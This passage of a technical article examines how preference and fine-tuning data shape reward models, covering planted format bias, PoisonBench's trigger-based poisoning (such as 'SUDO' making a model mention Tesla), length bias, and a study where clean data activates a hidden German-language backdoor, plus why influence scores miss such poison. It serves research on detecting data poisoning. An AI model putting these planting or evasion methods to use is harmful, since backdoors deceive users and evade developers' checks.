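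Refusal was the only behavior that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out, and the successes with OLMo 2 and Chatbot Arena also involved refusing or complying. This is probably because one response in such a pair refuses and the other doesn't, so individual examples show what the model learns. Of the side effects that Li and colleagues measured, privacy leaks seem the most likely to be traceable to individual examples in this way. Lower accuracy on factual questions may not come from any small set of comparisons.

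## Format bias and corruption that single-example scores can miss

An influence score estimates the effect of one comparison while the rest of the dataset stays fixed. It is less suited to faults caused by many comparisons together or by something missing from the dataset. For example, a few hundred comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer formatting such as lists or bold text.

### Five hundred pairs with bold text

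In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first measured how strongly existing judges favor formatting. They collected chatbot responses that used a given format, removed the format and had each judge choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. Counting each tie as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75%. In one example, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two calculations of a building's shadow length until the researchers added bold text to the other.

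To plant such a bias, they took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings and deleted every pair that contained the format. They then added a few pairs in which both responses had the same content but only the chosen one had the format. The table shows how often reward models built on Llama-3-8B and trained on this data preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs. Its counts of added pairs assume that the percentages refer to the original 71,600.

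| Share added | Pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | about 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | about 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | about 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | about 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each rate is uncertain by up to 7 percentage points. The first increase for bold text could therefore be due to chance, but the increase to 88% could not. Training used batches of 128 pairs, so at the 0.70% dose a typical batch contained only one biased pair.

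So few pairs are enough because the rest of the data contains almost no information about the format. Suppose 500 pairs differ only in bold text and the bold version always wins. The loss keeps falling as the margin for bold text grows, so only a weight penalty or the end of training limits the margin. If the dataset also has 10,000 similar pairs in which each version wins half the time, the bold version wins 5,500 of 10,500, and the best-fitting margin is only log(5,500/5,000) = 0.10.

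The Hessian in the influence formula reflects the same difference. At a margin of zero, each pair adds 0.25 to the curvature along the bold-text direction, so the total is 125 in the first dataset and 2,625 in the second. One biased pair therefore moves the weight for bold text 21 times as far in the first dataset as in the second.

The test can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, because any extra score for bold text is enough to decide between otherwise identical responses. Still, training with the biased reward models made the chatbots use more of the planted formats, and methods that repeatedly generate and score new responses increased this most. One such method, iterative DPO, produced about as much bias from 20,000 pairs as ordinary DPO did from 60,000.

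This bias can appear even when nobody plants it. When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted pairs in the dataset and added nothing, the reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Across UltraFeedback, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred responses and 27.9% of rejected ones. This pattern is much weaker than the planted one but is spread over far more pairs.

Deleting every pair with bold text or a list brought both rates close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better remedy was to split the score into a quality part and a format part, and to penalize any correlation between the quality part and the amount of formatting. This also brought the rates close to 50%, and accuracy on the same questions was 72.8%.

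Influence scores could miss the planted pairs. If no validation response contains bold text, the weight for bold text hardly affects the validation loss, and the pairs get scores near zero. If the validation set exposes the bias, deleting the highest-scoring pair still leaves 499 others. Adding up the pairs' scores, as with groups of Chatbot Arena votes, would estimate their joint effect, but someone would first have to suspect that the pairs belong together. Someone reading them one at a time might not suspect this, since a person could honestly prefer the version with bold text.

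### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, studied doses from 0.01% to 5% in language models trained by DPO. They added the question "What do you think?" to some Anthropic-HH prompts and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the chosen responses to mention a name, such as Tesla. They then measured how often the trained model mentioned the name when a prompt ended with that question. The logarithm of this frequency, f, rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoned share of the data, r. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fit was

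log f = 143.37r − 7.41.

Each extra percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their formula implies that very small doses do almost nothing. The formula also fails at high doses. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the name Trump, it predicts 27 mentions per response at a dose of 5%, but the researchers counted at most one.

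The curve for list bias had a different shape, with most of the increase coming from the first 100 pairs. A slight difference in score can decide the list-bias test, which compares two otherwise identical responses, whereas the other test requires the chatbot to write a name it would normally almost never mention.

The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the amount of poisoned data. With 3% of the data poisoned, Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 6.7 percentage points when the trigger was "please" and by 96.6 points when it was "SUDO". Fu and colleagues observe that triggers that don't fit their context tend to work better. This may be because many ordinary prompts in the data contain "please" and have responses that don't mention Tesla, while hardly any contain "SUDO". Attackers who select which comparisons to poison have also evaded existing anomaly detectors.

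Newer research on poison doses mostly concerns pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text before preference training. In 2025, Anthropic criticized measuring these doses as percentages, because training data grows with model size and a fixed percentage can imply more poison than any attacker could supply. A news report from the Chinese site 凤凰网, *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?", 2026), describes an experiment in which 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. An AI agent with 4 billion parameters produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of tests, even after later training on clean data, including DPO. But a test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach that figure if all attempts were equally likely to succeed. Larger models were more vulnerable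 in this experiment, while PoisonBench found no consistent effect of size.

### Length bias from correct labels

A reward model can learn to prefer long responses even if every label is right. Suppose the chosen response in each of seven comparisons is one point better and one point longer. The margin is then the quality weight plus the length weight, so the data determine only their sum. With the ridge penalty from the earlier toy example, both weights are 0.93.

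A list of suspicious comparisons can't repair this, because all seven have the same influence score, and deleting, reweighting or reversing any of them changes both weights by the same amount. The dataset lacks a comparison that separates quality from length. Adding four comparisons between responses of equal length, with the chosen response one point higher in quality, changes the weights to 1.46 for quality and 0.71 for length.

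Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create such comparisons on a large scale. In their causal account, a response depends on both its content and its length, and each affects the other. Ordinary comparisons therefore can't show how much of a preference is due to length. Counterfactual pairs change one factor while holding the other roughly constant. The method has four steps:

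1. Select comparisons in which the longer response won. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses at other lengths without changing their meaning.
2. Score the rewritten pairs with a reference model. If the ranking reverses in more than half of them, attribute the original preference to length.
3. For those comparisons, add the rewritten pairs that reversed the ranking to the training data, with the new winner as the chosen response.
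4. Also add pairs of similar length in which GPT-4o-mini has made one response less accurate or informative, with the original as the chosen response.

The first step kept only the 49,861 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer. The second step flagged 23,651 of these, or 47.4%, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset. The reversals don't prove that people had chosen responses for their length, because Kim and colleagues discarded the human labels at this stage and relied on the reference model's rankings.

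Some answers also can't be shortened without losing content. In the earlier red wine stain example, a one-line version of the longer answer would leave out most of the steps, so it could fairly lose to the other one-line answer. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, and the method depends on how well that classifier works.

They tested the trained reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter response, and on RewardBench.

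| Reward model | Shorter response preferred | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| ODIN, an earlier correction for length | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Counterfactual pairs, LoRA | 24.8% | 49.7% |
| Counterfactual pairs, all weights trained | 49.3% | 50.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on both tests. Training all the weights on counterfactual pairs therefore removed the preference for longer responses, but the model still showed almost no ability to recognize the better response. Its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, perhaps because the baseline had relied on length there.

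The results for chatbots were better. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model nearly halved the average response length compared with the baseline reward model and raised the win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from 28.5% to 32.6%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The chatbot trained with ODIN wrote even shorter responses but won only 11.3% of the time, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The benchmarks may not measure some ability that helped the new reward model score the chatbot's own responses.

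### Poison that needs clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that clean data can activate poisoned data that has little effect on its own. Earlier studies had found that clean data could leave poisoned data unaffected, weaken it or confine its effect to a trigger, but none had found that the poisoned data needed the clean data to work. In one of those earlier studies, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor however much clean text surrounded them.

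In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names. Training on the 5,000 Michael lists alone for as many steps had no effect, and using 20 times as many Michael lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

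The number experiment relies on a trait passing between copies of the same model through unrelated data, but the effect also appeared in a test without such transfer. The researchers labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 if they had a white patch in one corner. A small image classifier trained on 500 of these mislabeled images, along with correctly labeled digits from other classes, mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%.

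Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression. Each poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so the model could attribute German to either. Write t for the share attributed to the task and m for the share attributed to Michael, with 1 as the full effect. Leaving out random noise, the fit minimizes

n_p(1 − t − m)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·m².

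Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c come from the penalty on changing the model. The task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so attributing German to the task requires a smaller weight, which makes a much smaller than c. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

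m = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Ordinary chat prompts don't include the number task, so only m affects the model's answers to them. The table uses the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, with q set to 1.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
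| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German answers, which leaves the name as the explanation. Unrelated clean data has a q of 0 and doesn't help. Consistent with this, the model in the experiment never answered in German when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

The regression doesn't explain why a second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and an image classifier, but no reward models or preference data, so it is unknown whether preference comparisons behave the same way.

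The formula also shows how much an influence score can depend on the dataset. The influence of one example on m is the derivative of m with respect to that example's weight. An extra poisoned list raises m by only 0.00000006 when the dataset has 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, but the same list raises m by 0.000024, about 380 times as much, when the mixture also includes 5,000 clean lists.

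In that mixture, an extra clean list raises m by 0.000023, nearly as much as a poisoned one. Ranking lists by their influence on m would therefore barely separate clean from poisoned, and deleting the clean lists would also remove the backdoor.

A developer who buys preference comparisons from several companies should recalculate the scores after merging the batches, because scores computed on each batch alone may not apply to the combined dataset. Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many subsets of the data, would depend less on one particular mixture, but they require far more computation.

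### Tests with influence functions

No published study appears to have tested influence functions on planted format pairs, PoisonBench's triggers, length bias from correct labels, or poison that depends on clean data. The closest test used planted length flips, which involved wrong labels. The ties that Moya and colleagues selected by influence for DPO resemble counterfactual pairs, but the selection was meant to find useful additions rather than bad data.

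Research on subtle poisoning of fine-tuning data is more advanced. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studies traits that one model passes to another through examples that don't obviously display them. It reports that a method called GradDiff can identify the planted trait without supervision.

The format experiment would be a good first test for reward models, because its planted pairs are known and training takes only one pass over the data. Researchers could score the same 500 pairs with and without the ordinary formatted comparisons in the training set, using one validation set that contains bold text and one that doesn't.
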